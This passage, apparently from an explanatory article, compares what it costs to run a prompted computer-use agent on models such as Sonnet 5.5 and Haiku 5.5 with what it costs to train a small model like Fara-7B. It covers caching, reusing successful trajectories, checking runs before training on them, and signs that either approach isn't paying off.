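| Sonnet 5.5, no caching | $0.42 | 50,000 | 10 days |
| Sonnet 5.5 with one example trajectory, caching | $0.23 | 100,000 | 20 days |
| Sonnet 5.5, caching | $0.22 | 105,000 | 21 days |
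| Haiku 5.5, no caching | $0.02 | Never | Never |

Caching roughly halves the cost of a Sonnet run and doubles the time training takes to pay for itself. It also cuts the cost of adding one example trajectory from 20 cents per run to about one cent. Even for the weekly report, the agent can store the example at the first call and reuse it for the rest of the run, so the example adds only about three cents in total.

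Showing only the useful part of an example also saves money. Gupta and colleagues' software compared the agent's latest reasoning with the reasoning in stored trajectories, then added up to two matching snippets, usually two steps long, to the end of the prompt for a single call. This cost very little, though whole trajectories helped the agent more. Short snippets are especially useful when a prompt is near a price threshold. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, and the higher rate applies to the whole request, including cached text.

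Falling prices could eliminate the saving that pays for training. As the Haiku row shows, the number of tokens that cost 32 cents with GPT-5 in 2025 costs about two cents at Haiku 5.5's prices, slightly less than a run of Fara-7B did. But Haiku 5.5 may not be able to replace GPT-5 here, since Anthropic recommends it for simple, high-volume work such as sorting and extracting text, and it might need more steps or fail more often. The price of running a small trained model can fall too.

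Prices for top models have changed less. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Fable 5.2, down from $10 for Fable 5.1. But any price cut for the prompted agent reduces what training saves on each run, so a training project that takes three years to pay for itself is a much riskier investment than one that takes ten days.

### Start with prompting and keep the successful runs

Prompting is usually better for a new task, because nobody yet knows how often the task will come up, how the agent will fail or how soon the interface will change. A few weeks of prompted runs provide much of this information, along with training data. In the example above, generating 4,000 successful runs accounted for $8,000 of the fixed cost. A company that already uses a prompted agent has already paid for those runs, so its remaining fixed cost is $12,000 and it breaks even after about 30,000 further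 runs. At 5,000 runs a day and a 91% success rate, the company would collect more than the 4,000 examples it needs in one day.

The runs need checking before anyone trains on them. The automatic checks behind Fara-7B matched people's judgements 83.3% of the time and had a false positive rate of 16.7%, so some failed runs will have entered the training data as successes. A company with access to its own software can check runs more reliably by inspecting the result directly. For tasks that changed something in the imitation apps, Awadallah and colleagues compared the database before and after each run, and found this more reliable than judging from the agent's record.

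Successful runs are useful even without training. Gupta and colleagues reused each solved task as a possible example for the tasks GPT-4o hadn't yet solved, and collected solutions to 141 of 147 practice tasks. They then gave the smaller GPT-4o-mini well-chosen trajectories and snippets from these solutions. Its success rate was 14.3 percentage points higher than with one fixed example, and it took 40% fewer steps. Trying a cheaper model with good examples is worthwhile before paying to train a model.

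Training is the better choice when the agent handles enough tasks to recover the cost of training before the interface changes too much. It may also be necessary when screenshots can't leave the user's computer, since that excludes hosted models regardless of their price per token. Fara-7B, for example, is small enough to run locally.

### Signs that the choice isn't working

A prompted agent's cost is best measured per completed task, so that it includes the money spent on failed attempts. If the team keeps adding examples and rules while the success rate stays flat, the model probably lacks a skill that the prompt can't supply. An agent that repeats the same action without making progress is also a warning sign, because the team pays for its growing history at every step. The Fara-7B project discarded up to a quarter of the completed runs on long shopping lists because the prompted agents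 had got stuck in loops.

A trained agent may not be worth its cost if its success rate drops after each software update, if it needs retraining before it has recovered the cost of the last round, or if it does well on requests like those in its training data but people spend more and more time correcting the others. Automatic scoring can miss these failures. Fara-7B scored 73.5% on WebVoyager with an automatic judge but 62% when people checked its work. A team can catch these problems early by checking a sample of runs by hand and sending a small share of the same tasks to a current prompted model. If that model does as well at a similar price, there is no reason to pay for another round of training.
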